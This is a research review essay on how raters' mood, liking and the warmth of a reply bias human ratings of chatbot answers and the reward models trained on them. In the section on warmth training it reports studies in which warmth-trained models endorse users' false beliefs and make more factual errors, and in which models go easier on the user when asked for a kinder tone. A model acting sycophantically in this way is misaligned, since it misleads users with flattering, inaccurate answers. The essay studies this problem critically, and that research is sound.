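The experiments are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, a reanalysis on the research blog Data Colada, points out that people called on rainy days were unusually dissatisfied, while those called on sunny days were no more satisfied than usual. If sunshine had not raised anyone's answers, there was no effect for a reminder of the weather to remove. The groups were also tiny. The 84 people called were split across two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call, which makes about fourteen per group, and the room experiment had even fewer. With groups that small, chance could easily explain why a reminder affected people in good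 and bad moods differently.

The 1983 experiments are better evidence that gloomy raters mark things down than that cheerful raters mark them up. They don't establish that cheerful raters can't be corrected.

### Sunshine in larger samples

Researchers have since looked for the effect of weather in surveys with thousands of times as many answers. In *Subjective Well-Being* (2012), Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden matched an Australian household survey to weather records, usually from a station within twenty kilometres and close to the hour of the interview. Simonsohn puts the number of observations at 90,000. The survey returns to the same people in later years, so the economists could compare each person's answers in different weather. Comparing different people could hide a real effect of the weather. Active people tend to be more satisfied, and they also tend to be busier when the sun is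 shining, so interviewers would more often find them free on rainy days.

A day with one standard deviation more sunshine than average raised life satisfaction by 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The combined difference between the best and worst sunshine, air pressure and wind in the economists' data was 0.32 points, less than a fifth of the 1.71-point difference between sunny and rainy days reported in 1983.

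The economists still conclude, and say in their subtitle, that weather matters, whereas Simonsohn describes the effect in the same data as "basically zero". These views are compatible. The effect was large enough to detect in so much data, and the economists compare ordinary changes in weather to acquiring a mild disability, which moved the scale by only about 0.06 points. But an effect of 0.012 points is close to nothing for anyone worried about distorted ratings.

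Other large datasets give mixed but similarly modest results. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless analysed answers from a million Americans and found no effect of weather on life satisfaction, even on days much sunnier or cloudier than the days before. But *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a Chinese dataset in which satisfaction was slightly higher on sunnier days. Schwarz also cites research in 26 countries in which stock markets were more likely to rise when the sun shone in the city with the main exchange.

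Simonsohn considers three differences in method that could explain why the Australian effect was so much smaller than the one in 1983, but each explanation is doubtful. The original experimenters chose days on which they expected the weather to have a strong effect, but the result came from the rainy days, which were several days into a rainy spell, much like most rainy days in any survey. The Australians had answered many other questions first and might have blamed their mood on those, but the students had been up for hours before the call and also had plenty of other things to blame. Although a national sample is more varied than a group of students, the Australians' answers varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.52 against 1.69.

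He also compares the original result with other influences on life satisfaction. On the same scale, people who married in the past year and those widowed in the past year differ by about 1.5 points, which makes a larger effect from rain hard to believe.

### The size of the effect and the theory behind it

As Simonsohn says, none of this refutes mood-as-information. Weather can affect a rating in this way only by changing the rater's mood, and it may not change mood much. In *the mysterious inefficacy of weather* (2015), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni reports that researchers have mostly failed to find an effect of temperature, rain or humidity on mood, although nearly everyone believes in one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sunny day lifts mood by a tenth of a standard deviation, and that each standard deviation of mood lifts ratings by three tenths. Sunshine would then raise ratings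 by only 0.03 standard deviations, even though mood had a moderate effect on them.

Schwarz made a related objection in an email to Simonsohn. He said that the 1983 experiments were about the misattribution of mood, not about weather, and that the large surveys had not measured mood at all. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does little to support the telephone experiment. If weather hardly changes mood, it is even harder to see how a difference of 1.7 points arose.

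A better test is to change people's moods directly. In nine such tests published in 2017, Yap and colleagues found generally much weaker effects on life satisfaction than the early experiments suggested. These results count against the theory more than the weather data do, though a small effect is still possible.

In *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack raises a different objection, that an experiment that puts people in a mood can show that they *may* use their mood as evidence, but not that they do so when nobody has manipulated it. He adds that scores on questionnaires with several questions about life satisfaction correlate at over 0.8 across a month. Moods change within hours, so they can't be a major influence on answers this stable.

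Mood could affect ratings of chatbot answers more than this suggests. People have had years to think about their lives and can fall back on what they already believe, whereas a rater who sees an answer for the first time has no settled opinion of it. The Australian data offer some indirect support for this. Feddersen and colleagues found that weather had almost no effect on nine narrower questions, such as how satisfied people were with their job, health or home. Its effect on the broad question about life as a whole also faded as people gained experience with the survey. They think the weather sways people when a question is hard to answer, and judging how good a reply is overall is harder than checking whether a date in it is correct. But rating a chatbot's answer is very different from rating one's own life, and the effect in the Australian data was tiny.

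### When a good mood lowers the rating

A good mood can lower ratings as well as raise them. Västfjäll and colleagues review an experiment in which people rated funny film clips higher after an upsetting film than after a pleasant one, presumably because of the contrast. In another experiment, students in an unpleasant room were less satisfied with their lives in general, but more satisfied with their housing, than students in a pleasant room. Schwarz suspects that even a modest dormitory seemed luxurious by comparison.

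The effect of mood also depends on what the thing rated is meant to do. Happy people rated a sad story lower than sad people did, apparently because it had failed to make them sad. Schwarz and Clore compare this to tasting a biscuit that was supposed to be a salty snack, where the sweetness counts against it. Similarly, a rater in a good mood might mark down a letter of condolence that would have moved them on another day.

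Raters who know about their mood can also overcorrect. An interviewer who is miserable after a bad morning may blame the morning for all of the bad feeling, including any that was a sensible reaction to the job candidate, and give a mediocre candidate too high a mark. So there is no simple correction, such as subtracting half a point from every rating a cheerful person gives.

Mood may affect how long a rater keeps checking. Leonard Martin and colleagues asked happy and sad people to list birds. The happy people stopped sooner than the sad ones if they were thinking about whether they were satisfied with their list, because they felt satisfied, but carried on longer if they were thinking about whether they enjoyed the task. An annotator who keeps asking "Have I checked this enough?" might therefore check less when in a good mood, though nobody seems to have tested this.

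### Moods and strain among paid raters

Companies often hire raters through a few large vendors, and work of this kind can involve low pay, high quotas and disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that prolonged strain changes what these raters prefer. They predict that strained raters will come to favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort and are slow to get to practical advice. The strain could come from other work, such as labelling violent content for a safety team, or from ranking chatbot replies, because some of the conversations are about abuse or suicide.

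This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers have no direct evidence of such a change in people who rank chatbot replies. The evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation. They say the hypothesis would look weaker if raters' preferences stayed stable during a session and from month to month, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions.

Other researchers have mostly measured a decline or drift in annotators' work, without a known cause. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites research in which annotators' performance fell over long and repetitive sessions. It also describes a project whose annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and agreed with each other less from one batch to the next. The project's researchers did not investigate why. Tiredness, boredom,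 low spirits or harder texts could each explain the decline.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, which is about a habit of style in research papers on language technology, provides a small example from October 2026. Two annotators marked which passages they found annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the annotators labelled on a different day. Within each batch, the rate stayed flat. It looks as if the annotator was more irritable on the second day, but the researchers had already analysed the first batch by then, so the annotator may instead have had a better idea of what to look for.

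The passages came in random order, so the higher rate should have affected all kinds of passage alike. Estimates of the share of passages that are annoying would be quite different on the two days, but comparisons between kinds of passage were less affected.

*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes a system that chooses annotators by their past accuracy, mood and tiredness. In a simulation, it led to fewer labelling errors than a system that ignored mood and tiredness. But the simulation assumed that tiredness would worsen annotators' performance, by 2% in one version and 4% in another. The result therefore indicates how much a company might gain if real annotators behave as the simulation assumed, but it isn't evidence that they do.

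### Which moods survive a comparison

Whether a mood matters depends partly on how developers collect the rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add the rater's state to the Bradley–Terry formula:

p_s = σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s)).

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two replies, and s is the rater's state, such as calm or strained. The score r(x, y | s) is how good reply y seems to a rater in that state, and p_s is the chance that this rater prefers y to y′.

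Raters might compare two replies to the worker who wants to resign tonight, one candid and one that endorses the plan. When calm, they score the candid reply at 2.0 and the endorsing one at 1.5. With that 0.5 lead, they choose the candid reply about 62% of the time. If a sunny day adds one point to both scores, making them 3.0 and 2.5, the lead is still 0.5 and they still choose the candid reply about 62% of the time.

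On a rating scale, the extra point a cheerful rater gives stays in the data. If cheerful raters score the endorsing reply on Monday and calm ones score the candid reply on Friday, the worse reply scores higher, with 2.5 for the endorsing reply and 2.0 for the candid one. A pairwise comparison avoids this because the same person judges both replies in the same mood.

Some moods change the size of the lead without reversing it. If a rater is too contented to read closely and sees only half the difference between the replies, the lead shrinks to 0.25 and the candid reply wins 56% of the time. Close attention might double the lead to 1.0, which would raise the win rate to 73%. The careless rater's choice is weaker evidence, but it still favors the better reply on average.

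A mood can reverse the preference only by changing what the rater values. Suppose strained raters care much more about comfort, so for them the candid reply trails by 1.0 and they choose it only 27% of the time. Calm raters choose it 62% of the time, so if each group supplies half of the judgments, the candid reply is chosen about 45% of the time overall. Most judgments then favour the endorsing reply, although calm raters prefer the candid one. A reward model that fits this mixture exactly will give the endorsing reply a lead of about 0.22, which later training can amplify.

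With these numbers, the majority preference flips once strained raters supply about 35% of the judgments. This assumes that the calm raters are the ones to trust, which is a separate question. The numbers are also invented, and the real effect of strain could be far smaller. In one of the paper's own illustrations, strained raters supply 20% of the judgments, and strain raises their chance of preferring a certain kind of reply by 15 percentage points, which moves an even split only to 53%.

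### When averaging over raters helps

When companies collect judgments from many people, the effects of mood partly even out if the moods are independent of each other and push in different directions. Suppose mood adds 1.5 to the candid reply's lead for half the raters and subtracts 1.5 for the other half. The lead is then 2.0 for the first group, who choose the candid reply 88% of the time, and −1.0 for the second, who choose it 27% of the time. The average is 57%, so the right reply still wins, but with a smaller share than the 62% it gets from calm raters. Because the formula is curved, moods that cancel out in the scores still make a preference look weaker than it is.

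Averaging doesn't remove the error when most of the disturbed states bias ratings in the same direction. In the earlier example, strain always favoured the endorsing reply, so the expected result is 45% however many people take part. With 100 independent judgments, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and a cautious analyst might call the result a tie. With 10,000, it is about half a point, and the analyst would be confident that raters prefer the endorsing reply.

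Raters who share working conditions cause a further difficulty, because their judgments are not independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics to show how much this can matter:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Here n is the number of raters in each group, such as those who work for one vendor, and ρ is how strongly the judgments within a group resemble each other, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (complete agreement). Dividing the number of raters by D gives the number of independent raters who would provide the same precision. With groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are equivalent to only about 48 independent ones, and the standard error of a result near 50% rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 7. Nobody has directly measured ρ for people who rank chatbot replies. If it were 0.01, the same 1,000 raters would be equivalent to about 334.

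Because raters within a group resemble each other, a bad month at one vendor can have a large effect on even a big dataset, though the resemblance doesn't by itself push the result in either direction. The usual quality checks may miss this, since raters under the same strain will tend to agree with each other. Testing the reward model on new judgments from the same people won't reveal the problem either, because those judgments will be skewed the same way.

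## Liking and pleasure caused by the response itself

A rater can safely ignore a good mood caused by the weather, but a rater who ignored all pleasure caused by the response would lose evidence of its quality, because people often enjoy an answer for the things that make it good. Psychologists have long studied a version of this problem in workplaces, where managers rate employees they have come to like or dislike, and the employee's work may be the reason for the feeling.

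### Why liking and high ratings go together

Suppose a manager likes one of her analysts and gives him top marks. His reports may be good and arrive on time, which saves her trouble and makes her like him, and she marks them highly because they are good. Or his reports may be ordinary, but she marks them up because she likes him for supporting the same football club. Or his warmth may make her like him and also make clients open up to him, and she gives him credit for what he learns from them.

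In each case, a survey would show liking and ratings rising together. Telling the explanations apart requires changing something or holding something fixed. If good work causes the liking, her favourites should get no higher marks than other analysts who do equally good work. If liking inflates the marks, her favourites should get higher marks than those analysts, and an analyst should lose marks when she learns he supports a rival club, even though his reports are as good as ever. If warmth causes both the liking and the marks, the news about the club might cool her feelings, but his marks would fall only if he became curt with clients.

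All three explanations can be partly true of the same manager. A manager's liking for an analyst can also improve the analyst's work, since managers may give more help and better projects to people they like. The high marks would then be accurate, though colleagues could reasonably object to how the analyst earned them.

Chatbot answers raise the same difficulty. A clear explanation pleases readers because it is clear. A compliment makes readers like whoever gave it, as the research on flattery found, and may also raise their opinion of the rest of the answer. A gentle tone pleases a frightened person and may also help them take in what the answer says.

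### How much of the overlap is performance

*A meta-analysis of the relationship between rater liking and performance ratings* (Sutton, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) pools studies of how much raters like the people they evaluate and how highly they rate their performance. A strong correlation could come partly from raters favoring people they like and partly from real differences in performance.

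An example with invented numbers shows roughly how large that part could be. Suppose liking and ratings correlate at .7, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If performance were the only link between them, .7 would equal performance's correlation with liking multiplied by its correlation with ratings. If those two correlations were equal, each would have to be around .84, so how much managers liked people would have to closely match how well those people worked. If both were .6, performance would produce a correlation of only .36. Among people who performed equally well, liking and ratings would then still correlate at (.7 − .36)/(1 − .36) ≈ .53.

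The remaining correlation between liking and ratings may not all be bias either. Some of it may come from qualities, such as warmth, that deserve credit in certain jobs. The same manager also reports both the liking and the rating, so a manager who gives high scores on every scale adds to the correlation without favouring anyone.

Lefkowitz (2000), in *The role of interpersonal affective regard in supervisory performance ratings*, complained that most researchers simply assumed liking was a source of bias. In the research Lefkowitz reviewed, supervisors who liked a subordinate often gave higher ratings, and their ratings often showed more *halo*, meaning that one overall impression affected all of a person's marks. These supervisors were also less accurate and less inclined to punish poor performance. This reluctance to punish is hard to explain if liking is only a by-product of good work,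 because the supervisors liked these subordinates even though they worked badly.

Lefkowitz then proposed a model with 17 causal paths among ten factors, and classed each direct effect as a valid influence, a source of bias, or either, depending on the circumstances. The last category is the useful one for rating chatbots. For example, a hotel has good reason to count a receptionist's friendliness towards guests, but a firm would be wrong to let a bookkeeper's friendliness raise the mark for accurate accounts.

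### Ratings of work whose quality is known

Researchers studying a real office rarely have a measure of performance that doesn't depend on somebody's opinion, but in an experiment they can decide how good the work is. In *The effect of affect in performance appraisal*, a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, people rated instructors they knew only from written descriptions. Each description included incidents that showed whether the instructor taught well or badly, and separate words about character that made the instructor likeable, unlikeable or neutral. A pretest had established that these words implied little about teaching.

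The dissertation measured *differential accuracy*, which is roughly how well raters distinguish better from worse performance, whether or not their ratings are too generous overall. In the first experiment, with 288 participants, likeableness affected accuracy only in combination with how well the instructor taught and the rater's sex. In another, with 144 participants, some saw the rating form before reading about the instructor and others saw it afterwards. Those who saw it beforehand were more accurate, and liking and performance jointly affected accuracy only among those who saw it afterwards.

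One plausible reason is that people who know what they will have to rate can notice the relevant incidents as they read. Everyone else has to infer their ratings from a general impression, which includes liking. A third experiment fits this explanation, since the only significant predictor of accuracy was a measure of bias in what people recalled. The experiments count against the idea that liking raises every rating by a fixed amount, but they may understate its effect on a manager's ratings, because a few words about a stranger produce much weaker feelings than years in the same office.

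### Is a pleasant manner part of quality?

Whether a rating should reward a pleasant manner depends on the task. Someone who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol gets little more from a friendly answer than from a bare number. But someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly may stop reading at the first insult, in which case even a correct answer won't help them. A considerate manner is useful to that person even if they don't enjoy it.

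Raters may also want a pleasant conversation for its own sake. According to *Mind the Style* (2026), a friendly chatbot may give people a better experience without helping them do better at the task.

Measuring how much raters value manner requires changing the manner while keeping the content the same. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tries this with moral advice. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and selects cases where a commenter had told them they were. Some of the original comments were harsh; in one from the wider collection, a commenter tells a parent to "Grow up and be a damn parent."

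The researchers had language models rewrite the replies to be more *receptive*, that is, to show more willingness to engage with the other person's view while still disagreeing with it. The rewrites hedged claims, stressed points of agreement, acknowledged the asker's perspective, and phrased criticism more positively. The models were supposed to keep the verdict that the asker was in the wrong. An automated check found that 97.9% of a larger set of rewritten human comments kept it, and the researchers screened the pairs for the experiment by hand. The rewrites were almost the same length as the originals.

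Two hundred people each compared five pairs of replies without knowing which was the rewrite. On a seven-point scale, they rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher in quality than the originals (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.67). When a language model had written the original reply, the gain was 0.13 points (0.02 to 0.24).

Sympathy for the person asking doesn't seem to explain the larger figure. When participants had said beforehand that they thought this person was in the wrong, the gain for human comments was slightly larger, at 1.66 points, and the gain for model-written replies was 0.12 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

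The difference between 1.50 and 0.13 is surprising because rewriting made both kinds of reply much more receptive, by 2.70 standard deviations for human comments and 2.20 for the models' replies. Isley and colleagues point out that the models' originals were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human ones, which left less to gain. Participants also rated which reply the person would be more likely to listen to, on a scale from −2 to +2. Their preference for the rewrite shrank by 0.35 points for each standard deviation of receptiveness in the original. At that rate, the models' higher starting receptiveness would account for about 0.49 of the 0.76-point difference between human and model replies on this question.

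Better writing could account for some of the rest. A language model rewrote the human comments, and the researchers acknowledge that its versions may have been more fluent as well as more considerate. The models rewrote their own replies, so fluency probably changed little there. For a company that wants to know how much receptiveness would add to a modern chatbot, 0.13 is more relevant than 1.50, which mostly reflects what people gain when somebody stops being rude to them.

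The rewrites may also have changed more than the manner. Hedging was one of the techniques, and the automated check counted a softened "you're in the wrong" as the same verdict. But "You were wrong to read her messages" and "I think it may have been a mistake to read her messages" blame the same person with different degrees of confidence. The hedged version is less accurate if the case is clear and more accurate if it is doubtful. In a doubtful case, readers who prefer the hedged version are responding to its content as well as its tone.

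The people who rated these replies were onlookers. They predicted that someone who had just learned that they had behaved badly would listen more readily to the gentler reply. This is believable, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Training a model to be warm

A developer who sees results like these might well train a chatbot to sound kinder. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that such training can also make a chatbot wrong more often. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from conversations that ChatGPT users had donated, and instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rewrite each one in a warmer style while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models of various sizes, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

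They compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions had higher error rates on every kind of question, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points. An Oxford Internet Institute (2026) announcement with the same title gives the example of someone who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

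The gap in errors between the warm models and the originals widened when the user was wrong or sad. The researchers added mistaken beliefs to some questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points.

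These findings complicate the argument that a chatbot should be pleasant so that people will listen to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain chatbot is right 80% of the time and half of its users follow its advice. Out of 100 users, 40 follow good advice and 10 follow bad advice. If a warm chatbot is right 73% of the time and persuades 70% of its users, about 51 follow good advice and 19 follow bad advice. More people benefit from a right answer, but nearly twice as many act on a wrong one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the wrong answers do, and it surely isn't one when the advice is about heart attacks.

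### Whether warmth caused the errors

Training a model on anything new can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm responses were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across the tests, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

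The cold models are good evidence that retraining alone didn't cause the decline in reliability. They are weaker evidence that warmth did, because a concise, neutral style is closer than a chatty one to how people answer factual questions. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) challenges their conclusion on similar grounds. The researchers produced warmth through instructions, training on examples and reinforcement learning, then compared the results on 11 datasets to separate the effect of warmth from *distribution shift*, the mismatch between the text a model trains on and the tasks it later faces. They think the useful question is when warmth suits a task and when it interferes.

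The warm rewrites may also have changed the content of the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a random 50 of them with the originals. If 2% of the rewrites had softened a correction, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). More importantly, the style they taught included "validating language" as well as friendly pronouns and expressions of empathy. Such language can endorse a belief, as in "you're right to be worried", as well as acknowledge a feeling, as in "That sounds exhausting". A model that learns to do both as one style may endorse false beliefs too.

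The idea is hard to test because warmth rarely changes alone. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) varies warmth and correctness separately by having a chatbot rewrite one correct and one incorrect answer in a warm style. But every warm answer opens with "Amazing question!", so if readers trusted the warm answers more, the compliment might be the reason.

### Settling the answer before the tone

Isley and colleagues offer the best evidence that a model can change its manner without changing its judgment. They had models judge each quarrel twice, once in the words of the person asking and once in a neutral retelling about "Person A". A pair of judgments scores 1 if the model blames the person asking less when they tell the story themselves, 0 if it blames them more, and 0.5 if it blames them equally. An average of 0.5 means the model doesn't lean towards the user.

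The researchers then instructed two models to be more receptive. Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. A score of 0.56 means that the model went easier on the user more often than it was harsher, by a margin of 12% of all cases. Asking for a kinder tone changed some of the verdicts. Ibrahim and colleagues got a comparable result when they instructed three of their models to be warm without retraining them, though the extra errors were fewer and less consistent than after training.

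But when the models wrote their reply first and then revised its tone, under instructions to keep the original judgment, the scores were 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini. Receptiveness still rose by 1.4 and 2.1 standard deviations. So warmth comes with deference when a model produces both in one step, but settling the verdict first can largely separate them.

The test covered two models and one kind of question, and it measured only whether they leaned towards the person asking, so it doesn't show that a restyled answer about medicine would keep all its facts. The result still makes it unlikely that warmth requires error, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that it does. They suggest that models may have learned to link the two from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to avoid conflict, or from raters who rewarded warmth over correctness. If raters are partly responsible,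 how developers compare replies could reduce the problem or make it worse.

### What the worker's preference would show

Suppose people in the position of the worker who wants to resign tonight choose reply A over reply C 82% of the time. Reply A is warm and endorses the plan, while reply C is candid but not warm. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A then leads by 1.5 points, which could come from the warmth, the endorsement or both.

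Comparisons with B, which is as warm as A and as candid as C, can separate the effects of warmth and endorsement. If warmth accounted for all 1.5 points, B would beat C 82% of the time and tie with A. If the endorsement accounted for all of them, B would tie with C and lose to A 82% of the time. If warmth were worth 1 point and the endorsement half a point, B would beat C 73% of the time and lose to A 62% of the time. This assumes that the two effects add up, which may not be quite true, but using B is still far better than guessing from A and C alone.

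A preference for B over C is easy to defend. Both replies contain the same warnings, and someone who has just lost a promotion can reasonably want some kindness with them. The only concern is that the kindness may make the warnings less clear. A researcher could check by asking people afterwards what the reply had told them about the rent and the missing job offer. If readers of B remembered this as well as readers of C, the kindness didn't obscure the warnings and B deserves its higher rating.

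Both replies are warm, so warmth can't explain why the worker prefers A to B. The worker must like hearing that resigning tonight is right, or dislike hearing about the risks. Either reaction is caused by the reply itself and may be sincere. But it is evidence that A is better only if the worker has a reason to think the plan is good besides wanting to carry it out.

Automated tests for sycophancy can miss the difference between A and B. Isley and colleagues scored replies on four signs of sycophancy that researchers commonly use, such as validating the user and being positive. More receptive replies scored as more sycophantic (a correlation of 0.64). Rewriting human comments to be more receptive also raised their scores, although nearly all the rewritten comments still told the person they were in the wrong. A developer who trained a chatbot to avoid these signs would discourage B's kind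 opening sentences along with A's bad advice, and could end up with C.

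## Emotional support, where feeling better is part of the aim

The worker who lost a promotion wanted to know whether to resign. Someone else in the same position might write to a friend or a chatbot just for comfort. Feeling better is then the purpose of the exchange, whereas in a question about tax the pleasure of a compliment has nothing to do with the answer. If the reply comforts them and they say so, it is hard to see how anyone could tell them it was bad.

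This suggests a short argument that approval settles the quality of emotional support:

1. Emotional support aims at making a person feel better.
2. The person knows better than anyone else how they feel.
3. So if the person reports that the support made them feel better, it was good support.

Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) defend a similar view in *EmoHarbor*, where they object to outside experts judging emotional support. They imagine two people who have each given a bad presentation and are told, "Don't be too hard on yourself." A perfectionist may feel that the remark belittles their sense of responsibility, while a more resilient person may find it encouraging. An expert who reads only the conversation would probably give the reply the same mark in both cases.

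Ye and colleagues had fifty people discuss a personal problem with several chatbots and rate the conversations, then had language models guess the ratings. When one model saw only the conversation, its guesses about whether the person's mood had improved correlated with the person's own rating at 0.43. Adding a profile of the person and an account of their internal state raised the correlation to 0.61. For safety ratings, the same information raised the correlation only from 0.43 to 0.46, so knowing the person helped much more in judging mood than in judging safety. Ye and colleagues don't rely on mood alone, since they also count safety and progress with the problem as parts of good support.

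### What the person is in a position to know

Someone who says "I feel calmer" is rarely wrong about feeling calm. But for their approval to reflect the reply's value, they must also remember how they felt before and judge correctly whether the reply caused the change. The research on mood found that people notice what they feel more readily than what caused it. A person who writes to a chatbot at midnight and feels better at one o'clock may have calmed down because an hour passed.

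A person who feels better may not care why, but the reason matters to anyone who uses their rating to choose between two kinds of reply, because a reply shouldn't get credit for an improvement that time alone would have brought.

I can report whether I feel understood, but whether you have understood me also depends on what you took me to mean. I can usually check this, because you say something about my trouble that I hadn't told you, or you get it wrong and I correct you. If you just agree with everything I say, I may feel equally understood but have nothing to check.

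### Relief, understanding and coping

"Feeling better" can mean at least three different aims of emotional support: relief now, feeling understood, and coping or better health later. A widow who spends an evening talking about her husband may cry more and get less relief than she would have at the cinema, but she feels understood. Someone who asks a friend every night whether their partner still loves them may get both relief and understanding, but be no better at living with the doubt a month later.

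People who have had psychotherapy often want more from it than relief. Mad in America's *Therapy works but not for the reasons we usually measure* (2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Michaela Ladmanová and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies. Clients valued having fewer symptoms, but they also valued understanding themselves better, having more control over their lives and taking a greater part in social life.

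A defender of the argument could therefore say instead that support aims at whatever the person wants from it. This is more plausible, and it lets the person set the aim. But it no longer supports the conclusion, because if I want to cope better with my divorce, I can't tell you tonight whether the support helped me do that.

A person can also dislike support that is doing them good. Ueland, Rø and Danielsen (2026), in *Associations between symptom change and treatment satisfaction in specialized eating disorder treatment*, note that patients with eating disorders often report dissatisfaction with their treatment. They think this may be partly because these illnesses can feel to patients like part of who they are rather than something to get rid of. If so, a patient may give a low rating because the treatment was bad or because it threatened something they wanted to keep.

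### Where relief is enough and where it isn't

A woman in a hospice has a few days to live. She has said her goodbyes and put her affairs in order, but she is frightened at night. A nurse sits with her, holds her hand and talks about the garden outside. In the morning the woman says she was less afraid. It is hard to think of anything that could show the nurse's support was poor, because the woman had no later problem to prepare for and the comfort didn't depend on her believing anything untrue. In *Beyond Feeling Better*, Wang, Young and colleagues (2026) similarly think that validation and emotional support are the right response when stress is acute or a person can do nothing about its cause.

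Another woman finds a lump in her breast on a Friday night and tells a friend how frightened she is. "It can't be anything," he says, "you're far too young." She believes him and sleeps well. Her relief is as real as that of the woman in the hospice, and she might give him the same rating. But her fear was about the lump, and he eased that fear by telling her something false. Young women do get breast cancer, and because she believes him, she no longer sees a reason to go to a doctor on Monday.

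The lump may well be harmless, as most are, but his reassurance would still be unsound, and she would just have been lucky. He could have told her that most lumps are harmless and offered to go with her to the doctor, though that would probably have calmed her less.

One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the person would still be comforted if she learned the truth. The woman in the hospice already knows it, but the woman with the lump would lose her relief at once and probably be angry with her friend. She would then withdraw her approval.

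The test doesn't settle every case. Suppose the nurse tells the dying woman that her son is on his way when he isn't, and she dies content before she can find out. Some people would call this a kindness. Others would say she wanted her son to come, and believing he was coming gave her nothing she wanted. They disagree about whether feeling better was the whole aim, and they can't settle that by looking at her rating.

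### Four weeks with a companionable chatbot

Chatbots now give a lot of emotional support, and friendly ones get better ratings. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether the appeal lasts and whether the friendliness does people any good. They trained a *steering vector* for Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to change its manner. Adding this one made the model's replies more *relationship-seeking*, with jokes, claims to feelings and experiences of its own, and expressions of personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the replies cold and formal. They produced five versions of the model by varying the amount.

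They assigned 2,028 British adults at random to these versions. Each person talked to theirs for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal matters or about British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

After each conversation, the people in the four-week group rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. They found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 9.5) and 5.4 points more likeable, but not more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 2.3).

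The same people gave all these ratings minutes after the same conversation, so they could evidently distinguish a chatbot they enjoyed from one that helped them, which a single thumbs-up could not have shown.

The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded, with their lead on engagement falling from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. About half of the change came from people tiring of the friendly versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and the rest came from people warming to the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19. People liked moderately friendly versions best, and the most relationship-seeking version put some of them off.

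Kirk and colleagues measured mood just before and after each conversation, so people didn't have to remember how they had felt. People felt about 2.5 points more positive with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month too. At the end, the researchers combined questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general well-being into one measure of emotional health. The difference between the groups was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

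An interval that narrow makes a useful benefit from the friendlier manner unlikely. But the study compared a friendly chatbot with a cold one, so it can't show whether talking to either is better than not using a chatbot. The participants were also a cross-section of the public, and most probably had no pressing trouble on most days. A friendly chatbot might do more for someone in the first week of a bereavement.

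People who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off and the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful. They can only suggest this, because they didn't randomly assign people to either a single conversation or four weeks of them.

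### Coming back for more

Kirk and colleagues doubt that returning to a chatbot every evening shows that a user benefits from it, even though it seems a more convincing sign of approval than a thumbs-up. They borrow a distinction from addiction research between *liking*, the pleasure something gives, and *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less.

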